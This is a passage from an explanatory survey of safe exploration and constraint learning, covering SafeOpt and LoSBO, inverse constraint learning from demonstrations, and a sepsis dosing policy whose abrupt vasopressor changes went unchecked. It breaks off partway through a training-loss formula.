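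Distance is easier to picture on the ground than between controller gains, so suppose a robot is safe wherever g ≥ 0.2, and g changes by at most 0.3 per metre. The robot measures g = 0.8 at its position, without error. Two metres away, g is at least 0.8 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.2, so the robot can certify every point within two metres as safe. It can then drive to the edge of that circle and measure again. If it measures 0.5 there, it can certify points up to one metre farther out, but if it measures 0.2, it can certify nothing new.

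If the slope can in fact reach 0.6 per metre, the first reading justified certifying points only up to one metre away. The robot has certified points 1.5 metres away, where g could be as low as −0.1, and it cannot detect the mistake from the reading.

Overestimating the slope limit is safe but can stop exploration. Suppose the true limit is 0.3, the robot can stop only at points half a metre apart, and it measures 0.4 at its current position. Using the true limit, it can certify points up to 0.67 metres away, which includes the next stop, but if it assumes a limit of 0.6, it can certify points only up to 0.33 metres away and has to stay where it is.

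Even with the right limit, the algorithm can't cross a band of unsafe parameters to reach better ones beyond it. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore guarantees only that its extension of SafeOpt finds a result close to the best it can safely reach from its starting set.

In the quadrotor experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues regarded the slope limit as one more number to tune, so they left it out and relied on the Gaussian process's bounds alone. But they still had to make an assumption about smoothness when they chose the kernel's length-scale, which determines how quickly the correlation between performance at different gains fades with the distance between them. They set it to 0.05 because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain to make a large difference to performance. Too long a length-scale is dangerous in the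 same way as too low a slope limit, since the algorithm then infers too much from each flight.

### When the agent has to get back

SafeOpt can jump from one certified setting to any other, but a Mars rover has to drive between places and could get stuck in a safe one. For example, it might drop off a ledge onto level ground and be unable to climb back. Unless it had already certified another way out, it would have to stay there or cross ground that may be unsafe. Methods for sequences of actions therefore add a location to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from the current set and return to that set through certified locations.

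In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) try to speed up earlier methods of this kind, including Wachi and Sui's. The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so twice as many readings take about eight times as long. Murali and colleagues instead estimate g at each location with a weighted average of the readings within a fixed radius λ. On a map with a finite number of cells, each reading affects only the cells nearby. The program can keep running totals for every cell, so an update takes the same time however many readings came before.

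Noise in this estimate averages out as readings accumulate, but a reading taken up to λ away can differ from the local value by as much as Lλ, and more readings don't remove that error. In one experiment on a 20 × 20 grid, L was 0.08, λ was 1 and the noise level was 0.04. By the paper's formula, the error bound is about 0.33 after one nearby reading and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below Lλ, which is 0.08.

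Murali and colleagues assume that the agent starts somewhere safe, knows exactly where each action leads and knows a correct L, and that the noise averages to zero and is rarely large. Under these assumptions, they prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and ends up with nearly the best policy available within the safe region. The assumption about actions is strong for a rover, because its wheels can slip.

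On the grid, the new method and Wachi and Sui's both avoided violations and found similar rewards. The new method expanded its safe set more cautiously and needed more steps, but its running time hardly rose as the number of steps grew from 50 to 300.

The other test was a simulation on a 40 × 40 map made from orbital images of Mars. Slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe and covered a sixth of the map. The new method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while Wachi and Sui's took 10.73 seconds and had one. The gain in speed is large, but a difference of one violation is too small to rank the two on safety. Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified nearly three times as many safe states, but this claim is hard to interpret because the count they give, 1,979, is more than the 1,600 cells on the map.

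### When the smoothness bound is wrong

SafeOpt's proofs require confidence bounds that, with high probability, contain the true function at every setting and every step. Calculating a β that achieves this requires an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures roughly how large and how wiggly the function is relative to the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that nobody yet knows how to derive such a limit from realistic engineering knowledge. To the best of their knowledge, every implementation had instead used a rule of thumb, such as the β of 2 in the quadrotor experiments, so the theoretical guarantee does not hold.

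Berkenkamp and colleagues partly concede the point in their 2016 quadrotor paper, where they note that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure on each test, not over the whole series.

To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on each function. They calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10%, so SafeOpt's failures came from its confidence bounds. The last column of the table gives the true value of the setting that the method judged best, on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

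| Method | Runs that did not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
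| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

When SafeOpt assumed a norm of 2.5, its average violation rate was 0.859%, below the 1% it was meant to allow. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and on the worst one more than 13% of runs broke the limit. An engineer has one aircraft and can't tell beforehand whether it resembles the worst function. A very cautious guess doesn't solve the problem either, since with a norm of 20 about two thirds of the runs never started.

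LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It certifies a point using only the slope limit and a limit E on the measurement noise:

reading − E − L × distance ≥ h

The Gaussian process is still used to choose which certified point to test, but a poor model can now only lead to wasted tests. If both limits are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty. In the robot example, noise of up to 0.1 reduces the certified radius from 2 metres to 1.67. With that noise, a point where g is exactly 0.2 could give a reading of 0.1, which would look like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. To avoid such false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues doubled the noise bound E in their experiments. Doing the same in the robot example would reduce the radius to 1.33 metres.

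LoSBO's zeros in the table are to be expected, because the experiment gave it a correct slope limit, and its safety then follows from the proof. They don't show how LoSBO behaves when the limit is wrong. By the same arithmetic as in the robot example, it would then certify points it shouldn't.

So somebody still has to supply a smoothness assumption, and researchers disagree about which kind is easier to get right. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues wrote that a kernel is more intuitive to specify than a Lipschitz constant, and that the wrong constant makes the algorithm either too cautious or unsafe. They had written in 2015 that one can usually choose conservative kernel settings and accept more test flights. Fiedler and colleagues doubt that one can be conservative in this way about the norm, because users can't judge what a conservative value would be. They prefer a Lipschitz constant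 because it describes how sensitive a system is to a change in its settings, which engineers already think about.

Murali and colleagues also assume a slope limit, partly because it can be more intuitive to estimate from data. But as Fiedler and colleagues had pointed out, the measurements needed to estimate it must already be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving the limit from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation. That avoids the circularity, although any error in the simulator carries over to the certified region.

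### Somewhere safe to start

The algorithm also assumes that the starting settings are safe, and everything it certifies depends on that assumption. If a starting setting is unsafe, the first test may already violate a safety constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that in robotics, safe settings with poor performance are often available from simulation or domain knowledge.

A setting that is safe in one condition may be unsafe in another. In a later experiment, the quadrotor flew circles with a radius of one metre, first at 1 metre per second and then faster. Berkenkamp and colleagues made speed an input to the Gaussian process, so flights at one speed also provided information about slightly higher speeds. They always chose the highest speed for which some gains were already certified as safe, and reached 1.8 metres per second. If a new condition has no certified settings, the method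 has to stop until an expert provides one.

### Choosing what to measure

Berkenkamp and colleagues stopped one of the 2016 experiments after its first serious crash. They had switched to a more sophisticated controller and scored flights only by tracking error, or how far the aircraft was from where it should be. As before, the only safety requirement was a minimum score. Settings that made the aircraft chase its target aggressively scored well, but they amplified noise in the sensor readings, which can cause a crash.

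They then added a second safety function, based on the aircraft's highest rotation speed during a flight, because a quadrotor that oscillates around its target rotates quickly. The limit was 0.5 radians per second, and the manoeuvre is difficult to fly below 0.4, so the margin was small. With both requirements, the algorithm explored the settings again and stopped expanding its search before it violated either.

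Berkenkamp and colleagues blame the crash on the choice of safety measure, since tracking error did not capture the danger. As with the unlisted vase in Safety Gym, estimating what was already listed more accurately would not have helped. People had to add rotation speed to the list after the crash.

The measure also has to show how close a setting is to causing a crash. If g is 1 for an intact aircraft and 0 for a wrecked one, every reading before the first crash is 1, even if the last setting nearly caused a crash. No slope limit can be both correct and useful for such a function, because g drops from 1 to 0 between one setting and the next. A graded measure avoids this problem. For obstacles, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the smallest distance between the robot and the obstacle during a run.

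## Robots and drivers: constraints inferred from expert demonstrations

Most drivers recognise tailgating when they see it, but few could say at exactly what distance and speed it begins. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give tailgating as an example of a failure that is hard to specify, although recordings of people avoiding it are easier to collect. The quadrotor's engineers could score every flight, but here the only evidence is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of experts who presumably respect the constraint.

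A recording of safe driving doesn't show which alternatives are unsafe, so researchers infer them from what the expert didn't do. If an expert passes up a more rewarding path, a constraint probably ruled it out. For example, a lorry driver who goes through the town every day, when a bridge would be quicker, probably knows of a reason not to use the bridge.

### Five trips through the town

Scobee and Sastry turned this argument into a statistical method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Inverse reinforcement learning normally estimates the reward that an expert is pursuing. Their method takes the reward as known and estimates the constraint, in the form of a set C of things the expert must avoid. It assumes that the expert takes a trajectory ξ with probability

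P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise.

R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all trajectories that avoid C, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this maximum entropy model, the expert usually takes good trajectories but sometimes takes worse ones, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

For n demonstrations that all avoid C, the likelihood is the product of their probabilities:

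e^(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξₙ)) / Z(C)ⁿ

The numerator is the same for every such C, so maximising the likelihood means making Z(C) as small as possible by ruling out the most attractive paths that the expert never took.

Suppose the lorry driver can reach a depot over the bridge, through the town or round the ring road, for rewards of −2, −3 and −4 respectively. All five recordings show the driver going through the town.

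| Off limits | Probability of the town route | Likelihood of five town trips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.245 | 0.0009 |
| Ring road | 0.269 | 0.0014 |
| Bridge | 0.731 | 0.209 |
| Bridge and ring road | 1 | 1 |

Putting the bridge off limits multiplies the likelihood by about 238. Putting the ring road off limits too multiplies it by only a further 4.8 or so, because a driver who can't use the bridge would mostly choose the town anyway.

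Both factors are above 1 because ruling out an unused path always shrinks Z. Maximum likelihood on its own would therefore forbid everything the expert didn't do. To prevent this, the method adds one prohibition at a time, choosing the one that raises the likelihood most, and stops when the gain falls below a threshold.

Choosing that threshold is difficult because different thresholds within the usual range can produce different constraints. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, measure the gain as the average rise in log-likelihood per demonstration, and cite a usual range of 0.01 to 2 for the threshold. In the lorry example, the gain is 1.09 for the bridge and 0.31 for the ring road, so a threshold of 0.1 would forbid both, 0.5 would forbid only the bridge, and 1.5 would forbid neither.

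Averaging lets the same threshold work for any number of demonstrations, but it ignores the extra evidence that more demonstrations provide. If only the bridge were closed, a driver would choose the town five times in a row about 21% of the time, so five such trips are weak evidence that the ring road is closed too. Twenty in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is about 0.2%, but the average gain is 0.31 in both cases.

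The answer also depends on how consistently the expert pursues reward. If all three rewards were doubled, the modeled driver would pick the best open route more reliably, which would raise the factor for the bridge to about 24,000 and lower the factor for the ring road to 1.9. If the real driver is less consistent than the model assumes, the method will infer a prohibition from what was only a habit.

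### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

A robot with continuous movements has too many possible trajectories to add up. Malik, Anwar and colleagues extended the idea to such settings in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which gave the approach its name. They replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network and alternated between two steps. In the version that Yang and Sibai set out, the first step trains a policy π on the usual constrained problem, with the current learned cost ĉ in place of a known one and a small threshold. The second step looks for the cost function that best separates this policy from the expert's policy π_E:

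ĉ = the c that maximises J_c(π) − J_c(π_E)

In the lorry example, the learned cost starts at zero everywhere, so the policy takes the bridge. The expert never takes it, so the second step puts a cost on the bridge. In the next round, the policy goes through the town as the expert did, so their routes no longer differ. This version never puts a cost on the ring road, because a policy that only maximises reward never goes that way. If the first step instead samples routes from the maximum-entropy model, 27% of its trips use the ring road once the bridge is closed, and the second step may then put a cost on the ring road too.

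The program learns that the bridge is off limits only after the policy has crossed it, so the training loop is hard to run on a real lorry. Offline versions learn from fixed recordings instead, but those recordings still have to include some bad driving.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to how the standard loop judges a whole trajectory. The network estimates the probability that each step is safe, and the loop multiplies these probabilities to score the trajectory. A hundred steps rated 0.99 each score only 0.37 together, which can make the agent very cautious. But the agent can still favor steps rated near 0.5 if their reward is high enough. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead judge each step separately and keep the estimated value of unfamiliar states below that of the nearest demonstrated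 ones, without trying to recover the constraint.

Yang and Sibai used the loop to train safety filters. A safety filter changes a controller's command as little as possible when that command would lead somewhere unsafe. One of their four simulated tasks was to steer a simple car around a circular obstacle to a goal. Across the four tasks, the filters performed about as well as filters trained on the same data with the true safety labels. However, the researchers generated the demonstrations with controllers that used the true constraint. They also set by hand the learned cost above which a state counts as unsafe, using 0.4 for the car, 0.3 for a pendulum and 0.6 for a quadrotor.

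Results on more complicated robots are worse. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, tested ICSDICE, an offline version of the loop, on a simulated two-legged runner. The runner earned reward for speed in either direction, but a hidden rule forbade it from going more than 3 units behind the origin. After training, it still broke the rule on 83 of every 1,000 steps.

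Even a perfect version of the loop learns something slightly different from the rule. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, with suitable demonstrations, the ideal result is the set of states from which no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure. For example, a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared. An expert at that speed is never closer than 40 metres to a wall, so the learned constraint forbids every closer position at that speed. If the brakes slow the lorry by 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 25 metres. The rule against hitting walls still applies to a lorry with different brakes, but the learned constraint will be too strict if the brakes are better and too loose if they are worse.

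### What safe demonstrations can't show

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, worked out how much an observer can prove from safe behaviour alone. They describe experts as minimising a quantity, such as path length, and assume that the observer knows what this quantity is and how the machine moves. If a demonstration is optimal, every trajectory that has a lower value of this quantity and obeys the known rules must break the unknown one.

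The method divides the space into cells and randomly generates many trajectories that score better than the demonstrations on the task's objective. It then looks for a set of unsafe cells that every demonstration avoids and every generated trajectory crosses at least once. Suppose a generated trajectory crosses cells 3, 4 and 5. From that trajectory alone, we know only that at least one of the three is unsafe. If demonstrations cross cells 3 and 5, cell 4 must be unsafe.

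In one example, the robot crosses a grid of 25 cells that contains a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ possible obstacles, about 34 million. Four demonstrations leave 256 if the observer uses only the fact that they are safe, and 3 if the observer also uses the trajectories that would score better than the demonstrations. These 3 differ only in two cells, at least one of which is unsafe. More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish them, because no task has a better-scoring trajectory that crosses only one of the two cells.

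Chou and colleagues also prove that if the machine moves at most Δx in one time step, an observer can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the obstacle's edge. This is because every other state on the lower-cost trajectory must already be known to be safe, so the state in doubt is one step from a safe one. For a robot that moves half a metre per step, only the outer half metre of a four-metre pond can be proved unsafe. This is usually harmless, since the robot would have to cross the edge to reach the middle, but parts of the edge may also be impossible to prove unsafe. For example, if a robot minimises path length, driving straight along a wall provides no evidence of the wall, because no shorter path exists.

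The same reasoning applies to places the expert had no reason to enter and to limits that never affected the expert's behaviour. If no better trajectory crosses the field behind the depot, the demonstrations can't show whether the field is safe. Similarly, a speed limit of 90 km/h can't be inferred from demonstrations in a lorry that can't exceed 80. In both cases, the missing constraint matters only when the job changes, for example when the company buys a faster lorry.

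Real experts aren't optimal either. If a driver's cost may be up to 10% above the best possible, only trajectories whose cost is lower by more than that margin are certain to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues tested a softer version of this rule on people steering a car round a box and between trees in a driving simulator. They treated any trajectory with a cost below 90% of the human's as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability of being unsafe from 1 to 0 as the cost rose from 90% to 100%. For a drive with a cost of 20, an alternative with a cost of 17 counted as certainly unsafe, and one with a cost of 19 as unsafe with probability 0.5. The error was larger than in any of their other experiments, which they expected because some of these labels would be wrong.

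Telling the program which feature matters makes the problem much easier. In another test, a robot crossed hilly ground on which it would slip if the slope reached 0.05. The method recovered this limit exactly from a single demonstration, choosing among candidates spaced 0.005 apart. But the researchers had already specified slope as the relevant feature, so the method would have searched for a slope limit even if the real danger had been mud.

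### Off limits or just disliked

Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function because otherwise an observer can't tell whether the expert was obeying a rule or following a preference. Suppose no rule covers the bridge, but the lorry driver dislikes it enough to lower its reward by 3 units, to −5. The driver then goes through the town with probability 0.665, compared with 0.731 if the bridge is off limits. Five trips through the town would favour a rule over a dislike by a factor of only 1.6. A stronger dislike would be even harder to distinguish from a rule.

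The difference matters when the reward changes. If an urgent delivery adds 5 to the reward for crossing the bridge, a driver who only dislikes the bridge will usually take it, but one who knows that it can't bear the lorry's weight still won't.

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner and colleagues infer which behaviour is safe without needing to know the experts' rewards. They use the fact that mixing policies averages their expected costs. Suppose that one safe driver brakes hard twice a trip and never swerves, and another safe driver swerves twice a trip and never brakes hard. If the constraint limits some weighted sum of braking and swerving, then a policy that averages one of each per trip is also safe, whatever the weights are. The method is cautious because this argument covers only behaviour that lies between the demonstrations. It can't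 certify a policy that brakes hard twice and also swerves twice, even if the true limit would allow it.

The inverse constrained loop may not add anything to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The loop's first step typically uses a Lagrange multiplier, so the policy maximises J_R − λJ_c. Since the program is already learning c, it could learn λc as a single penalty, without a separate multiplier. This would be inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth take roughly this view in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and report that a simpler method did as well as or better than earlier ones on simulated robots.

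This is a good reason to try the simpler method first. But the demonstrations only show that a penalty was large enough to outweigh the rewards available at the time. A penalty of 3 on the bridge explains the five trips almost as well as a prohibition does, but it fails on the urgent delivery.

Demonstrations from experts with different goals can help separate rules from preferences. If a driver who dislikes the view from a bridge avoids the bridge, and a driver who loves the view avoids it too, a rule against crossing becomes more plausible. Shah and colleagues build on this idea in their method, multi-objective constraint inference (MOCI). It assumes that the demonstrations come from K types of expert, each with its own reward weights, and that all the experts obey the same prohibitions. The trajectories have no labels showing which expert produced them.

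The method repeats three steps. It estimates how likely each type is to have produced each trajectory. It then adjusts each type's reward weights to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it. Finally, it forbids the unvisited states whose exclusion most raises the likelihood of all the demonstrations together, until the gain falls below the threshold.

Shah and colleagues tested this method on small grids of grass, rocks, ordinary ground and water. They mixed ten trajectories from a simulated expert who preferred grass with ten from one who preferred rocks. Water was off limits to both. The method learned both preferences and marked the water as off limits, but it also marked some tiles of ordinary ground that neither expert had happened to visit.

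On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI inferred the constraint with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The comparison favours MOCI because the other two methods were designed for experts who all want the same thing.

It is less clear that separating the experts caused the improvement. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with K set to 1, which treats all the experts as having the same preferences. Over 50 repetitions, the average error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, and the standard deviations were above 0.03. MOCI found 93.5% of the forbidden states with one type and 95.5% with two. Most of its advantage over the older methods therefore probably comes from something else, perhaps from estimating the rewards at all. The grid may also be too easy a test, since water was the only thing both experts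 had to avoid.

MOCI requires the designer to choose K beforehand. It also can't represent a limit that experts occasionally break, such as a speed limit. Shah and colleagues hope to apply it to cancer treatment, where clinical records would serve as the demonstrations.

### Signs that something held the expert back

A demonstration can also contain direct evidence of a constraint, much as a ball that stops partway down a slope is evidence of a fence. Gravity still pulls the ball downhill, and the fence pushes back just as hard. Without a fence, the ball would come to rest only on level ground, so an observer can infer the fence even if it is invisible.

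The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions state this mathematically. Under mild assumptions, they hold at any best solution of a constrained problem. Suppose the lorry driver wants to park at x = 5, next to a loading door, and the cost of parking elsewhere is (x − 5)². An unknown line at θ marks the furthest point at which parking is allowed. The conditions are:

- x ≤ θ, so the driver obeys the limit.
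- λ ≥ 0, so the limit can only push the driver back from the line.
- λ(x − θ) = 0, so the limit pushes only if the driver is right at the line.
- 2(x − 5) + λ = 0, so the push cancels the driver's remaining wish to move.

If the driver parks at x = 3, the last condition gives λ = 4. Since λ isn't zero, the driver must be at the line, so θ = 3 and one demonstration has located the constraint exactly. If the driver parks at 5, λ is 0 and the limit doesn't bind, so the line could be anywhere from 5 onwards. If the driver wanted to park at 3 because the door was there, an observer who assumes the driver wanted to park at 5 will mistakenly infer a constraint at 3.

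A robot's trajectory has conditions like these at every time step, with further multipliers for the laws of motion. Older methods of this kind needed equations for those laws. Zhang and colleagues instead train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the robot's next state. When they knew the form of the constraint except for one number, a single demonstration was often enough to find it. For an obstacle that a simulated swimming robot had to avoid, they estimated a radius of 0.22 when the true radius was 0.20. For a quadcopter, they recovered the exact value. For a four-legged robot with a true limit of −3, their method estimated −2.05, which is too strict. ICSDICE, given the same form of constraint and extra data, estimated −3.99, which would let the robot violate the true limit.

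When the constraint's form is unknown too, Zhang and colleagues' Counterfactual KKT method represents the constraint as a neural network and trains it on safe demonstrations only. The KKT conditions supply part of the training signal, but they apply only where the expert went, so the method also needs examples of what the expert avoided, which it generates itself.

The program takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and creates 64 variants by changing the actions at random. It runs each variant through the learned model of the robot's motion and adds the reward over the 24 steps to an estimate of the reward still to come, since a quick sprint might leave the robot in a bad position. If a variant scores higher than the expert's actions from the same starting point, the program treats it as a violation and trains the network to assign it a positive constraint value. In the lorry example,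 the program would simulate a trip over the bridge, find that it was faster, and infer that crossing is prohibited without sending a lorry across.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a better variant must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is optimal and both the learned model and the estimate of future reward are exact. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. The model is a particular concern because it is trained only on safe behaviour but used to predict what happens outside it. The proof also shows only that at least one of the 24 steps is unsafe, while training raises the average over all of them, so it also penalises some safe steps. The KKT part is also approximate. It treats each time step separately because the full conditions made training numerically unstable on two robots and made the reward collapse on the others.

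The first tests used four mazes with hidden obstacles. For each method, Zhang and colleagues labelled the 15% of positions with the highest learned values as unsafe. They then divided the area where the learned and true obstacles overlapped by the total area that either covered. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425, although ICSDICE had received extra recordings that could include violations. Because the researchers fixed the share of positions labelled unsafe, the score measures how well a method found the obstacles' shape and position, but not whether it would have got their size right by itself.

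When a planner used the learned maps to reach a goal, it spent 8.5% of the time inside an obstacle in one maze and 9.3% in another, compared with 20.0% and 20.9% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the planner clipped corners and spent 3.2% and 6.0% of the time inside obstacles.

The harder tests used five simulated robots, each with a hidden rule. The table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 steps. In the last column, the program also had to learn the reward from examples of its values.

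| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Counterfactual KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Four-legged robot, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| One-legged hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Two-legged runner, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Two-legged walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

Counterfactual KKT did better than ICSDICE on every robot when given the reward. Its advantage was largest on a robot that was rewarded for going faster but had a speed limit, so small changes to the robot's actions quickly produced violations. The runner's limit was on its position, which changes only gradually, and this makes the limit harder to find this way. This explains only part of the pattern, because the walker also had a speed limit and still broke it on 74 steps in 1,000.

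In the robot tests, only the constraint network learned from safe data alone. To train the final policy for each robot, Zhang and colleagues used 200,000 further steps of poorer behaviour, after removing those the network classified as unsafe. They did this to keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair, but this means the tests did not include a complete system trained only on safe recordings.

The last column shows how much the method depends on knowing the reward. With a learned reward, two of the five robots did worse than with ICSDICE. The KKT conditions use the reward's slope, and a network can predict rewards accurately while getting their slope wrong. Zhang and colleagues reduced the runner's violations from 133.5 to 51.1 by also training the reward network to match the true slopes, but a designer who doesn't know the reward won't have those slopes.

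### Asking for a better demonstration

Most of these methods use whatever recordings exist, but an observer who can request more can learn as much from one well-chosen demonstration as from many ordinary ones. Suppose the observer already knows that the bridge is off limits and wants to know whether the ring road is too. Each ordinary trip through the town raises the likelihood of a ring-road prohibition by a factor of 1.37. If the driver is given a different job, for which the ring road is worth −1 and the town still −3, and goes through the town anyway, that single trip raises it by a factor of 8.4, more than the five ordinary trips combined.

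In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) automate this choice for robots by selecting where each demonstration starts and ends. They first use the KKT conditions to find the points where existing demonstrations touched the boundary of the unknown constraint, and the direction straight back from the boundary at each point. They then fit a Gaussian process, the kind of model SafeOpt uses, to this information and draw several plausible obstacles from it.

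For each plausible obstacle, the program finds the point on its edge where the model's uncertainty is highest. It picks a start and a goal on opposite sides, so that the straight line between them passes just inside the suspected obstacle. An expert who wants a short path has to bend round the real obstacle, if there is one, and so traces its edge at that point. This works where the obstacle bulges outwards. Where the edge curves inwards, a line at right angles to it is more likely to work. Because the shape is unknown beforehand, the program requests a demonstration for each line.

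Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. Using a simple simulated vehicle, they checked 2,500 points for each of three obstacles. Their method classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of the points correctly, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% for random choice. On the third obstacle, that is 11 wrong points instead of 127. The remaining errors matter more than their number suggests, because they tend to lie along the obstacle's edge, where a robot looking for a short path will go. On a simulated quadcopter, accuracy was 99.19%, compared with 94.23% for random choice. The researchers also tried the method on a real robot arm with seven joints. They report that it was more accurate than random choice but give no figure.

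The requests can be unsafe, because placing a start or goal close to a suspected obstacle risks placing it inside the real one. Qiu and colleagues usually accepted a point if the model gave at least a 55% probability that it was safe, and for some points they required only 30%. This didn't matter in simulation, where a program computed the demonstrations, but a human expert would have to check each starting point and refuse the unsafe ones.

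## Sepsis treatment: a constraint missed before training

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, and when blood pressure falls too far, they also give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. There is no consensus on how best to balance the two. Intensive-care units record each patient's doses and outcome, so their records form a very large set of demonstrations. Researchers hoped a program could learn from these records to choose better doses than doctors usually do.

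### Learning doses from hospital records

The best-known early system is the AI Clinician, published in 2018, which *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) describes as a first step towards automated management of sepsis. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues had used a similar set-up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). They took the records of 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care in the United States, and divided each patient's treatment into four-hour steps. The state was a list of 48 numbers, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. For both fluid and vasopressor, they sorted the non-zero doses into four groups of equal size and added "none" as a fifth option, which gave 25 possible combinations.

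The reward was 15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. Smaller rewards during the stay depended on the SOFA score, which summarises organ failure, and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A rise of 2 in the SOFA score lowered the reward by 0.25, and a rise of 1 in lactate lowered it by about 1.5. The reward had no term for how abruptly a dose changed.

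A neural network then estimated the total future reward for each state and each of the 25 combinations. The policy recommended the combination with the highest estimate. The program learned entirely from past records and was never used to treat anyone.

### Two reasonable doses, one dangerous step

Vasopressor doses should change gradually. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change in dose affects the patient almost at once. A sudden increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse. Fluids have a half-life of hours, so sudden changes in their dose are less dangerous.

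A policy that uses only the patient's current state can easily break this rule. Suppose the network's estimate is 9.1 for no vasopressor and 9.0 for the highest dose. Four hours later, the patient is slightly worse, and the estimates are 8.9 and 9.0. The two estimates are nearly equal both times, but the recommendation goes from no vasopressor to the highest dose. A doctor might find either recommendation defensible on its own, but not such a large change within four hours.

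Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, checked for such steps. They trained a policy with a slightly modified version of Raghu and colleagues' method, counting deaths within 90 days instead of deaths in hospital, because some patients who are unlikely to survive go home. They then asked, as a safety engineer would, which of the policy's recommendations could hurt a patient.

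Their five vasopressor options had typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (all vasopressor doses below use this unit). Doctors usually consider a dose above 0.5 high and rarely exceed 1.0. Jia and colleagues defined a dangerous change as the largest possible one, from 0 to 0.786 or back in a single step, and counted how many of 2,160 test patients had at least one such change.

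| Policy | Patients with a jump of 0.786 | Share of time on a vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| First learned policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 170 (7.87%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The last column gives the total reward each policy would earn, as estimated by a model of patients fitted to the records. The policy with the most jumps has the highest estimate, so anyone choosing by this number alone would have picked the policy that Jia and colleagues considered unsafe.

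The rule was already known. Jia and colleagues cite a paper on training nurses to adjust vasopressors. The AI Clinician's developers included practising clinicians, so medical expertise on a team doesn't guarantee that the program will include every rule. A rule that everyone on a ward follows may be especially easy to leave out because nobody there needs to state it.

### How they changed the training

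Jia and colleagues made two changes. They added the most recent change in vasopressor dose to the state, and they added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ max(|Q| − 20, 0) + λ₂ max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

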